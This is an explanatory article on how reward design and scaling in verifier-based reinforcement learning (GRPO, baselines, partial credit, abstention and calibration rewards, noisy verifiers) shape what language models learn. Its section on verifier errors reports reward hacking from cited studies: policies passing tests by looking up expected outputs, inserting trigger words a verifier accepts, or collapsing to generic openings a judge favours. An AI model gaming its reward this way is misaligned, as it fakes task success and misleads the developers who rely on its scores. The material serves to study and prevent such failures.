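# How the reward scale shapes what reinforcement learning learns from a verifier

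## How a verifier's verdict becomes a change in the model

Reinforcement learning from a verifier trains language models on tasks whose answers a machine can check. The model receives a prompt, such as a mathematics problem or a request for a program, and writes an answer. A verifier (an answer matcher, a suite of software tests, or sometimes a second language model) scores the answer, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Developers apply the method after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, mainly to improve mathematics, coding and other reasoning. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a repeated loop that reshapes the model's distribution over outputs. The model in training, viewed as this distribution, is called the policy.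 A rollout is one answer sampled from the policy, or one whole episode if the task takes several actions.

What a designer wants is converted several times before it affects the model's parameters. Suppose the designer wants programs that work. The verifier runs each program and outputs, say, a list of the tests it passed. A rule chosen by the designer turns that list into a single number, the reward. The training algorithm compares the reward with a reference level to get the advantage. The optimizer multiplies its update by the advantage, which is the only information it receives from the verifier's output. Each conversion can lose information. The test log may show that one program failed on a single unusual input while another did not even compile, but if both get the same advantage, training treats them alike.

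### The policy gradient and the baseline

The rule that connects a reward to an update is much older than language models. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, studied policies that follow the gradient of expected reward, and counted an earlier method, Ronald Williams's REINFORCE, as one example. For a prompt $x$ and a complete answer $y$, the REINFORCE form of the gradient is

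$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R(y)] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the policy gives to the answer, and $R(y)$ for the reward. The expression $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is a direction: move the parameters that way and this particular answer becomes more likely. So the recipe is to sample an answer, find the direction that favors it, and step along that direction in proportion to the reward. Averaged over many samples, the steps point toward higher expected reward. Nothing in the formula differentiates the reward, which is why a test suite or any other program can supply it.

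In this raw form the method is noisy. If every reward is positive, every sampled answer gets a push upward, good or bad, and the good ones gain only because their pushes are larger. The remedy is to subtract a reference value $b$, the baseline, and to use $R(y) - b$ in place of $R(y)$. That difference is the simplest kind of advantage. As long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled answer, the subtraction leaves the expected update where it was. The extra term averages to

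$$b \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;=\; b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;=\; b\,\nabla_\theta 1 \;=\; 0$$

because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1 whatever the parameters are.

A toy policy with one parameter shows how much the baseline can matter. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) uses such a policy for its calculations, with the parameter setting the probability of passing. At a pass rate of one half, the direction term is +0.5 for a pass and −0.5 for a failure. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, a pass contributes 0.5 and a failure contributes 0, for an average of 0.25. Adding 100 to both rewards changes these contributions to 50.5 and −50. The average is still 0.25, but any small batch of samples is now almost pure noise. Subtracting a baseline of 100.5 makes each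 sample, pass or fail, contribute exactly 0.25. In real models, which have billions of parameters, a baseline never removes the noise this completely, but the effect has the same source.

### The GRPO advantage

Older methods often train a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward and serve as the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without one. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and computes for each

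$$\hat{A}_i \;=\; \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

where $R_i$ is the rollout's own reward, $\bar{R}$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When only a final score is available, every token of the rollout (every word or word fragment) receives this same advantage. In the original experiments the group held 64 answers and a trained reward model did the scoring; a program that returns 1 or 0 can take its place without any change to the formula. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the resulting number is entirely about how a completion compares with its peers on the same prompt.

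The group mean in the numerator includes the rollout's own reward, so it is not quite a baseline independent of the answer. Bay and Yearick show that this is harmless, because subtracting the group mean gives $(G-1)/G$ times the result of subtracting the mean of the other rollouts, which is a proper baseline. For a group of eight the factor is 7/8, and a slightly larger learning rate makes up for it. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, changes which quantity the training maximizes.

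GRPO also uses ratio clipping, which limits how far one update can move the policy, and a KL penalty, which discourages drift from a reference model. *DeepSeekMath* adds the KL penalty directly to the training objective rather than to the reward, so the penalty affects the parameters separately from the advantage. The verifier's verdict still affects the parameters only through $\hat{A}_i$.

### Eight programs and ten tests

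In one example, the policy writes eight programs for a coding problem with ten tests, and they pass 10, 9, 6, 6, 3, 0, 0 and 0 tests. The designer chooses a pass-or-fail reward, which is 1 for a program that passes all ten tests and 0 for any other. One program earns 1 and seven earn 0, so the group's mean reward is 0.125 and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{1 \times 7}/8$, or about 0.331.

| Tests passed | Programs | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
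|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | +0.875 | +2.65 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.38 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.38 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.38 |

The figures assume the population standard deviation, which divides by 8 inside the square root. Software that divides by 7 gives +2.47 and −0.35 instead. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention as one of the things the estimate depends on. Its formula also adds a small positive constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all rewards in a group are identical.

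The program that passes nine tests has the same advantage as the three that pass none, so training pushes down the probability of its tokens as strongly as theirs, even in the lines that are right. A reward equal to the fraction of tests passed would distinguish it from the other three. The pass-or-fail rule removes this difference before the group comparison, so no later step can recover it.

Parts of a program that is "pushed down" can still become more likely, because the eight programs share parameters and probably share code. If the nine-test program opens with the same twenty lines as the fully correct one, those lines get a coefficient of +2.65 from the correct program and −0.38 from the nine-test program, so on balance they gain. (GRPO also averages over each answer's length, which changes the exact weights.) A near miss that resembles the correct program can therefore benefit from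 its success, while one that takes a different and perhaps better approach gets no such help.

### Which changes of scale matter

Giving a reward of 10 for a pass instead of 1, or −1 for a failure instead of 0, does not change which policy is best. If every rollout's total reward $R$ becomes $aR + c$, with $a$ positive, then every policy's expected reward $J$ becomes $aJ + c$, so the ranking of policies stays the same. However, the constant must be added once per rollout. A bonus of 0.1 on every step adds 5 to a rollout of fifty steps and 1 to a rollout of ten, which creates an incentive for longer rollouts.

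Other changes to the reward can reverse which of two policies is better, even if they keep every program in the same order. Suppose one policy always writes a program that passes six of the ten tests, and another writes a program that passes all ten half the time and none otherwise. If the reward is the fraction of tests passed, the first policy is better, by 0.6 to 0.5. If the reward is the square of that fraction, the second is better, by 0.5 to 0.36. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) explain in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that preferences between uncertain outcomes are preserved only by adding a constant to the total reward and multiplying it by a positive number. A wider range of changes preserves the set of optimal policies in a fixed environment. For example, a policy that could write the perfect program every time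 would do so under either reward. But Skalse and colleagues observe that practical algorithms may never find the global optimum, so it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking of policies. That seems right for language models, where training usually stops well short of a perfect pass rate.

Harmless changes of scale can still affect learning, though GRPO's formula cancels them. Multiplying all eight rewards by 100 and adding 7 leaves the advantages at +2.65 and −0.38. The small constant in the denominator makes the cancellation slightly inexact, but only when the rewards barely differ. In variants that only subtract the mean, such as Dr. GRPO, the scale carries through to the gradient, and its effect then depends on the optimizer. Under plain gradient descent, as *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) sets out, the size of the update is the learning rate times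 the size of the gradient, so giving a reward of 10 instead of 1 for a pass has the same effect as raising the learning rate tenfold.

Adam, a widely used optimizer in deep learning, removes much of this effect. For each parameter, it keeps running averages of the gradient, $\hat{m}$, and the squared gradient, $\hat{v}$, and moves the parameter by the learning rate times $\hat{m}/(\sqrt{\hat{v}} + \epsilon)$. Kingma and Ba (2014) point out that multiplying all gradients by $c$ multiplies $\hat{m}$ by $c$ and $\hat{v}$ by $c^2$, so $c$ cancels. The cancellation is exact only if $\epsilon$, a small constant that prevents division by zero, is itself zero. It also requires $c$ to stay the same throughout training, which *Unit Scaling* (2023) states explicitly.

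The second condition is easy to break by accident, for example by raising the reward for a pass from 1 to 10 in the middle of a run without group normalization. With Adam's default settings, $\hat{m}$ adapts within a few dozen steps, while $\hat{v}$ takes thousands. If the gradient is otherwise steady, the updates grow to about five times their former size after about seventeen steps, and a thousand steps later they are still about 25 percent larger than before the change.

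In *Return-based Scaling*, Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) measured how far Adam evens out update sizes in agents that learn to play Atari games. Large losses all led to updates of roughly the same size, but losses below about 1 led to smaller updates, and $\epsilon$ set the threshold. Correcting the reward scale made no meaningful difference to performance when an agent learned one value function (a prediction of future reward), but it brought a large gain when the agent learned ten in one shared network, with different reward scales and time horizons. Adam can cancel a factor common to the whole gradient, but it cannot rebalance parts of the gradient that have already been added together. These agents learned value functions by regression, so the numbers do not carry over to language models, but Adam cannot rebalance summed gradients there either.

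The same limit applies to any term with a fixed weight, such as the KL penalty. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that, with a KL term, adding a constant to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but multiplying the reward changes it unless the KL weight is multiplied by the same number. *DeepSeekMath* used a KL weight of 0.04. In a method that does not divide by the standard deviation, raising all rewards tenfold at that weight has the same effect on the optimum as cutting the weight to 0.004. The optimum moves because the KL term did not scale with the reward. The same thing happens in GRPO if a designer multiplies the verifier's part of the reward but leaves an added length penalty unchanged.

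Even a constant reward offset can slow learning when a critic supplies the baseline, because the critic has to learn the offset first. In the Atari game Skiing, which gives large negative rewards at every step, Schaul and colleagues found that a value function starting near zero could need 500 million frames before its average prediction was accurate. Starting it at a suitable offset made learning faster. Using a group mean as the baseline removes the offset immediately.

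### Where the signal departs from the aim

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what the designer wanted. A rising reward curve alone does not show which conversion went wrong. The reward can diverge from the designer's intent for three reasons, which are worth separating because fixing one does not fix the others.

A verifier can pass an answer it should fail, or fail one it should pass. For example, if it checks a program with ten tests, a program can pass them all by looking up the expected outputs in a table. Clay and colleagues had a milder form of this problem when they trained models to produce a particular film quotation. Their check accepted any output that contained the quotation, so they added a length penalty to stop the models from earning the reward by rambling.

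The extreme case is a reward drawn at random. A fine-tuned OLMo 3 model trained this way on 100 mathematics prompts fell from 86 percent to about 32 percent on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, within 400 steps. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on random rewards and a similarly narrow set of prompts, improved on its mathematics benchmarks. The proposed explanation is that such training reinforces whatever the model was already likely to answer, which helps if those answers were mostly right. Two model families are weak evidence for a general rule, but Qwen's improvement is a reason not to treat a better benchmark score as proof that the verdicts were sound.

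The reward scale can fail to match the designer's priorities even when the verdicts are correct. Every test result for the nine-test program is accurate, but better tests cannot settle whether it deserves the same reward as a program that does nothing. That depends on what the designer would do with it. A nearly working program is very useful to someone who will go on to fix it, but may be useless or harmful in a system that runs it unattended. A scale can also reward near misses too generously. In the quotation experiment, Clay and colleagues replaced pass-or-fail with a score for closeness in spelling, and a model that had already learned the quotation ended up producing the exact text less often than under pass-or-fail. They think the score probably gave too little incentive to go from a close approximation to the exact string.

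The signal can also change after the reward is computed, as when large rewards are clipped or when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. In the group of eight, the single passing program has an advantage of +2.65. If seven programs had passed, each would have had an advantage of +0.38 and the one failure −2.65. If all eight had passed, every advantage would have been zero. The reward for a correct program is 1 in all three cases. Someone who inspects only the verifier and the reward function will find nothing wrong, because the change happens later, in code that usually belongs to the training library.

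## Using a pass-or-fail reward

With a pass-or-fail reward of 1 or 0, the average reward on a prompt is the pass rate $p$, so the only way to raise it is to raise the chance of full success. Of the two policies in the earlier example, the one that always passes six of ten tests now gets 0, and the one that writes a perfect program half the time averages 0.5. This ranking is right if only a fully working program has any value.

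A pass-or-fail reward also leaves less room for mistakes in the scale. Squaring a graded reward can reverse which of two policies is better, but recoding a pass-or-fail reward only shifts and stretches it, so the order of the two policies holds as long as a pass still earns more than a failure. A pass-or-fail reward also has no intermediate score for the policy to settle on, unlike the reward in the quotation experiment by Clay and colleagues. A policy can still exploit a verifier that passes bad answers, but it needs a full pass to gain anything.

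### Silent groups

The main cost is that a group gives no signal when all its verdicts agree. For a prompt with pass rate $p$, the $G$ rollouts in a group all pass with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. Both cannot happen at once, so the probabilities add:

$$P(\text{silent}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Pass rate | Silent at G = 8 | Silent at G = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 85.1% |
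| 0.05 | 66.3% | 44.0% |
| 0.50 | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 66.3% | 44.0% |

The formula treats pass rates of 5 and 95 percent alike, but less is lost at 95 percent, where the policy has little left to learn. At 5 percent it has a lot to learn, but two in three groups of eight answers contain no correct one to learn from.

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems. They used the share of 64 attempts that Llama-3.1-8B got right as each problem's pass rate. They calculated that 44 percent of groups would be silent at a group size of 8, and drawing groups directly from the recorded attempts gave 43 percent. The calculated share falls slowly as groups grow, to 32 percent at 16 rollouts and 17 percent at 64. Llama got either all 64 attempts right or all 64 wrong on 11.2 percent of the problems, and Bay and Yearick count these as silent at any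 group size. The true share of problems that are always silent is probably lower, since a problem with a pass rate of 1 percent has a 53 percent chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts.

### Discarding silent groups or avoiding them

One remedy is dynamic sampling, part of a method called DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization). As Bay and Yearick describe it, the trainer samples more prompts than it needs, discards the silent groups and keeps the mixed ones. Silent groups add nothing to the reward part of the update, so discarding them does not change that part's direction. The mixed groups that replace them make each update less noisy. If the run uses GRPO's KL penalty, discarding a silent group also removes that group's pull toward the reference model.

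The trainer still uses compute to generate every rollout it discards. If a share $s$ of groups is silent, the trainer must sample $1/(1-s)$ groups on average for each one it keeps. That is 1.8 groups at the Big-Math rate of 44 percent, but 13 groups of eight for a prompt with a pass rate of 1 percent. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, policies learned fastest with resampling but needed 3.5 times as many samples. The simulation used 6,000 one-parameter policies instead of a language model, so the factor is only a rough guide.

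The other remedy is to predict which questions will give mixed groups before generating any answers. In *Goldilocks RL*, Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026) train a second, small language model, the selector, to do this. It predicts the standard deviation of the rewards in a question's group, which is largest when half the answers pass. The trainer draws eight candidate questions at random and usually takes the one with the highest prediction, but one time in five it picks at random so that the selector also gets feedback on questions it would not have chosen. The policy then answers the chosen question 16 times, and the selector learns from the observed standard deviation.

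On OpenMathReasoning, a set of more than three million problems, this method had higher held-out accuracy than ordinary GRPO for all five models tested, by 2.7 to 4.3 percentage points. It reached GRPO's final accuracy in 28 to 64 percent fewer steps. On a smaller set of about 50,000 problems, it needed 26 to 78 percent fewer steps. On that set, however, another method that keeps a record of past results for each question reached 38.9 percent accuracy on the largest model, compared with 36.0 percent for this one. Such records are more useful when the same questions come up repeatedly.

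The selector used one of the eight GPUs, so Mahrooghi and colleagues cut the policy's batch to seven eighths of its usual size. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, they also compared elapsed time, including the selector's work, and the method still did better than GRPO. The experiments cover only mathematics and models of up to 7 billion parameters, and they do not show whether selection beats other uses of the same compute. Selection also changes which problems the policy practices on, so in effect it weights them by difficulty.

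Selecting questions by their predicted spread works better than selecting those with a predicted pass rate of 50 percent. Suppose the predictor cannot distinguish questions the policy always solves from questions it never solves. If the two kinds are equally common, its best prediction for each question is a 50 percent pass rate, but every group will be silent. A predictor trained on the spread learns to output zero for both kinds. Mahrooghi and colleagues found fewer silent groups with their selector than with one that targets a 50 percent pass rate.

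### Coding the two values as 0/1 or −1/+1

Some implementations give a failure −1 instead of 0. Whether this matters depends on what the trainer does next. For a group of eight with one pass, the numbers that multiply the update are:

| Treatment of the reward | 0/1 coding: pass, failure | −1/+1 coding: pass, failure |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract mean, divide by standard deviation | +2.65, −0.38 | +2.65, −0.38 |
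| Subtract mean only | +0.875, −0.125 | +1.75, −0.25 |
| Neither | +1, 0 | +1, −1 |

As with other changes of scale, GRPO's formula cancels the difference, while subtracting the mean alone leaves the −1/+1 gradient twice as large.

Without a baseline, training with 0/1 rewards raises the probability of answers that passed and ignores the rest, so a batch with no passes produces no update. With −1/+1 rewards, training on the same batch lowers the probability of every answer in it. Averaged over many samples, the two updates point in the same direction. But at a pass rate of 1 percent, 92 percent of batches of eight contain only failures, so a 0/1 run rarely updates, while a −1/+1 run mostly lowers the probability of the answers it samples.

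A failure gives less guidance than a success. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that negative examples show what to avoid but not where the probability should go. If there is one right answer and thousands of wrong ones, making one wrong answer less likely mostly raises the probability of whichever other answers were already likely.

### What the scale teaches about guessing

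A question-answering model can also decline to answer. Suppose it earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If its best guess has a probability $q$ of being right, guessing earns $q$ on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing never does worse. Switching to −1/+1 doesn't change this if abstaining also earns −1.

Charging $c$ for a wrong answer while leaving abstention at 0 changes the decision. Answering then earns $q - c(1-q)$ on average, which is positive only if

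$$q > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile above 50 percent confidence, and a penalty of 9 raises the threshold to 90 percent. In general, the threshold is the difference between the rewards for abstaining and for a wrong answer, divided by the difference between the rewards for a right answer and for a wrong one.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train models with rewards of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Their baseline gave −1 for both wrong answers and abstentions. They also tried rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for abstaining. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt. The thresholds are calculated from the formula, while the shares of right answers and the baseline's share of abstentions are calculated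 from the published scores.

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (pass-or-fail) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

As the threshold goes up, abstentions rise and wrong answers fall, as the formula predicts. Between the last two rows, about 63 percent of the answers given up were right, within the expected range of 50 to 75 percent. But between the second and third rows, only 13 percent were right, below the expected 25 to 50 percent. The models' implicit confidence is evidently imperfect, though some of the difference may be chance because these are separate training runs.

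Wei and colleagues recommend a reward of 0 for abstaining because it gave the best "truthfulness" score, defined as the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. That score counts a right answer as +1, an abstention as 0 and a wrong answer as −1, the same values as the winning reward, so the result is roughly what one would expect. If the score had counted an abstention as half a right answer, the +0.5 reward would have won by about two points. The designer has to choose the threshold based on how much harm a wrong answer does.

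Averaged over four benchmarks, the three-valued reward cut wrong answers from 47.7 to 18.8 percent, but it also cut right answers from 52.2 to 44.4 percent. Some of that loss is intended, since a model that declines to answer whenever its confidence is below one half gives up some guesses that would have been right.

A third value also gives a training signal in some groups where a pass-or-fail reward gives none. If half the rollouts are wrong and half abstain, the pass-or-fail reward gives them all the same score, while the three-valued reward favors the abstentions. With rewards of +1, 0 and −1, abstentions have a positive advantage whenever the group has more wrong answers than right ones. This is the same 50 percent threshold, estimated from a sample.

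Another design has the model state its confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use a reward they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and the reward is

$$R = C - (q - C)^2$$

where $C$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward works out to

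$$p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero when the model states its true chance of being right. The remaining term, $p^2$, is largest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model can't increase its expected reward by giving a worse answer to look well calibrated.

Not every calibration score has this property. With the logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, an honest answer with a 50 percent chance of being right gets an average reward of −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero gets 0. The deliberately wrong answer gets a higher average reward whenever the honest one has less than about a 65 percent chance of being right.

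Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs (a modified version of the HotpotQA dataset). Calibration error, roughly the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers, was 0.37 after pass-or-fail training and 0.03 with RLCR. Accuracy was nearly equal, at 63.0 and 62.1 percent. In mathematics, the error was 0.26 after pass-or-fail training and 0.10 with RLCR, again with nearly equal accuracy.

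The pass-or-fail model is a weak comparison because it never practiced stating its confidence. A separate classifier trained to judge its answers reduced the error to 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.10 in mathematics, but required running a second model. RLCR's advantage was clearer on other datasets. After training on HotpotQA, its error on those datasets was still large at 0.21, compared with 0.24 for the classifier, 0.40 for the untrained model and 0.46 for the pass-or-fail model.

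During training, a penalty for wrong answers fixes how confident the model must be before it answers. If the model states its confidence instead, users can decide how much confidence they need. The same model can then serve a casual user and a doctor, provided its stated confidence is reliable on their questions.

### Random verifier errors

So far the verdicts have been correct. Now suppose the verifier passes a wrong answer with probability $a$ and fails a right one with probability $b$, whatever the answer looks like. Right answers pass at a rate of $1-b$ and wrong ones at a rate of $a$, so the observed pass rate is

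$$(1-b)\,p + a\,(1-p) \;=\; a + (1-a-b)\,p$$

The constant $a$ has no effect on the expected gradient, and the factor $1-a-b$ shrinks it. As long as $a+b$ is below 1, a higher true pass rate still means a higher expected reward.

This holds even when most rewarded answers are wrong. Suppose 5 percent of answers are right, and the verifier misjudges 10 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones. Then 4.5 percent of all answers pass correctly and 9.5 percent pass by mistake. About two thirds of the passes are errors, but a right answer is still nine times as likely to pass as a wrong one.

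In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out what this does under GRPO. The gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers is $(1-a-b)/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Errors also change $\sigma$, so the gap can shrink by more than the factor $1-a-b$ suggests. In the example above, it falls by half rather than by a fifth. The analysis predicts that if $a+b$ is below 1, the policy eventually reaches the same accuracy as with a perfect verifier, but takes longer. If $a+b$ equals 1, it predicts that the policy drifts, and if $a+b$ is above 1, that training makes the policy worse. Rad and colleagues deliberately corrupted test results while training Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python, and found that training switched from improving the model to making it worse where they had predicted.

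However, a model that learns more slowly can finish a run of fixed length with a lower score. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives the final scores from this experiment when $1-a-b$ was 0.3. The model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. Models also differ in how much reward error they tolerate. In another experiment in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 percent on a mathematics benchmark after the experimenters flipped the rewards for 40 percent of questions, compared with 75.9 percent without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent were flipped, although the formula predicts only slower learning at that level.

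Random errors also create a training signal in groups that should have none. If the policy cannot solve a prompt and $a$ is 0.1, 57 percent of groups of eight will contain both passes and failures. A wrong answer that is the only one in its group to pass gets an advantage of +2.65. Over many groups these updates cancel out, since random errors favor no particular wrong answer, but they add noise. Dynamic sampling makes this worse because it discards the groups in which the verifier correctly failed every answer and keeps the ones with errors.

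*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes the claim that this kind of training is robust to noise. It argues that an earlier noisy dataset contained many correct labels, and that random flips are a poor model of verifiers that apply fixed rules. With a dataset of truly wrong labels, dynamic sampling did no better than plain GRPO. Gupta and Joshi explain the conflicting findings by the type of error. The destructive labels were the model's own wrong answers, so each one consistently rewarded a mistake the model was already inclined to make.

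### Errors the policy can repeat

Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers correctly, and $m$ the probability that it writes a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the expected reward is $p + m$. When the verifier accepts wrong answers at random with probability $a$, $m$ equals $a(1-p)$, and the policy can raise its reward only by being right more often. When acceptance depends on the content of the answer, the policy can also raise its reward by writing more of the wrong answers that pass.

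The error rate measured before training is then a poor measure of the risk. If the verifier accepts any answer containing a certain word that the policy rarely uses, $a$ starts close to zero and grows as training reinforces the word.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this on arithmetic tasks with verifiers that accepted any answer containing a trigger. Gupta and Joshi report that with the word "python" as the trigger, accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent with a correct verifier. With "Certainly" as an opening word, it leveled off at 64.3 percent. When the "python" trigger worked only 80 percent of the time, learning was much slower but did not fully collapse, and at 50 percent the policy did not exploit the trigger. This fits the average rewards, since a wrong answer with the trigger gets the trigger's success rate and an honest attempt gets the policy's pass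 rate. A trigger that works half the time therefore gives less reward than an honest attempt once the policy solves more than half the problems.

The same thing happens with verifiers that nobody has sabotaged. In one run in the survey, a language-model judge tended to accept generic openings, and 94 percent of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". A persistent error does less harm if the policy cannot exploit it. Faulty test suites for short programming problems raised the training reward by 8.4 points but left held-out accuracy almost unchanged. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps.

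Whether passes or failures are more reliable depends on the verifier. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* uses only rejections for training, because false passes reinforce shortcuts. This suits test suites, since failing a valid test proves a program wrong but passing every test does not prove it right. Answer matchers for mathematics tend instead to reject right answers. On one benchmark in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a rule-based matcher rejected 10.4 percent of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its passes were more reliable than its failures. A language model checking the same benchmark accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of right ones. If those errors were random, training would still move in the right direction, with about half the signal. If the policy can learn which wrong answers the verifier accepts, the average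 error rates no longer predict the result of training.

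## Giving partial credit

In the earlier example of eight programs and ten tests, a pass-or-fail reward treated seven of the programs alike. If the reward is the fraction of tests passed, the group's mean is 0.425 and its standard deviation is about 0.383. GRPO's advantages then change as follows:

| Tests passed | Programs | Advantage, pass-or-fail | Advantage, fraction of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
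| 10 | 1 | +2.65 | +1.50 |
| 9 | 1 | −0.38 | +1.24 |
| 6 | 2 | −0.38 | +0.46 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.38 | −0.33 |
| 0 | 3 | −0.38 | −1.11 |

The program that passes nine tests now gains almost as much as the correct one. Training also reinforces the programs that pass six tests, because six is above the group's average. The correct program receives 41 percent of the upward push in the group, compared with all of it under pass-or-fail.

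In return, partial credit leaves fewer groups silent. If the best program had failed one test, the pass-or-fail reward would have given all eight programs an advantage of zero, while the fraction would still have separated them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Beyond Binary* while training Qwen3-8B to write programs with up to four attempts per problem. Typically 60 to 70 percent of groups were silent with pass-or-fail rewards, while their own form of partial credit kept the share below 25 percent for most of the run. Rewarding the plain fraction of tests passed also made silent groups much rarer, but the resulting model solved fewer competition problems than the one trained on pass-or-fail rewards.

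### How a likely but mediocre answer takes over

One explanation comes from Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They study a softmax policy, which gives each answer $y$ a score $z(y)$ and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Language models choose each token this way. In the simplest case, every answer has its own independent score. Let $V$ be the policy's average reward. Raising one score raises that answer's probability and lowers all the others, and the gradient of $V$ works out to

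$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial z(y)} \;=\; \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

An answer's score grows at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage. The score of a very good answer that the policy rarely gives can therefore grow more slowly than the score of a fairly good answer that it gives often.

Their simulation has five possible answers. The best has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and the other three have −1. The mediocre answer starts with a probability of 0.5, and the best starts at 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15. The formula gives these initial growth rates, first with the true rewards and then with the mediocre answer's reward cut to −1:

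| Starting probability of the best answer | Best, true rewards | Mediocre, true rewards | Best, after the cut | Mediocre, after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.095 | −0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.18 | −0.10 |
| 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.255 | −0.15 |

In the first row, the mediocre answer's score grows eight times as fast as the best answer's. The best answer has the largest advantage, but its probability falls at first because probabilities must add up to 1 and the mediocre answer's probability is rising so quickly. In the simulation, the policy concentrated on the mediocre answer and stayed there for a long time. It stayed longer when the best answer was rarer at the start. When the mediocre answer got −1, the policy moved directly to the best one. Shang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained on sampled answers instead of exact gradients.

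The delay is long because learning nearly stops once the policy has settled on the mediocre answer and almost never gives the best one. Suppose only these two answers still have noticeable probability, and the best one has probability $p$. The gap between their scores then closes at a rate of $0.4\,p\,(1-p)$, which is about a tenth as fast at $p = 0.001$ as at $p = 0.01$.

Their main theorem compares two training runs from the same starting point. One uses the true rewards, and the other gives the mediocre answer the lowest reward. For any length of time $T$, if the best answer starts out rare enough, the run with the true rewards needs at least $T$ longer to come close to the best possible reward. The proof has three steps:

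1. With the true rewards, the mediocre answer's score grows so much faster that the best answer's probability keeps falling until the mediocre answer has nearly all of it.
2. A policy that almost always gives one answer has a tiny gradient. If $\pi_0$ is the best answer's starting probability, getting away takes a time of at least order $\pi_0^{-14/13}$.
3. With the mediocre answer at the lowest reward, every answer except the best has a negative advantage throughout, so the best one gains from the start. This takes a time of at most order $\pi_0^{-1}$.

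The theorem assumes a single prompt, a finite list of answers with independent scores, exact gradients and extremely small steps. It also assumes that all the bad answers have the same reward, zero or below. The detailed version restricts the starting policy too. With the simulations' rewards, the bad answers together must start with between 4 and 8 percent of the probability and the best answer with less than about one millionth, which leaves more than 90 percent for the mediocre one. The simulations start well outside this range, so they are separate evidence that stalling can happen in less extreme cases.

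"Arbitrarily long" also needs some care, because the theorem is about the difference between two times, and both grow as the best answer gets rarer. A rare answer is therefore slow to learn even without partial credit. The ratio of the two bounds grows only as $\pi_0^{-1/13}$, so making the best answer a million times rarer multiplies that ratio by about three. The true ratio may be larger, since one bound is a minimum and the other a maximum, but the theorem does not show this.

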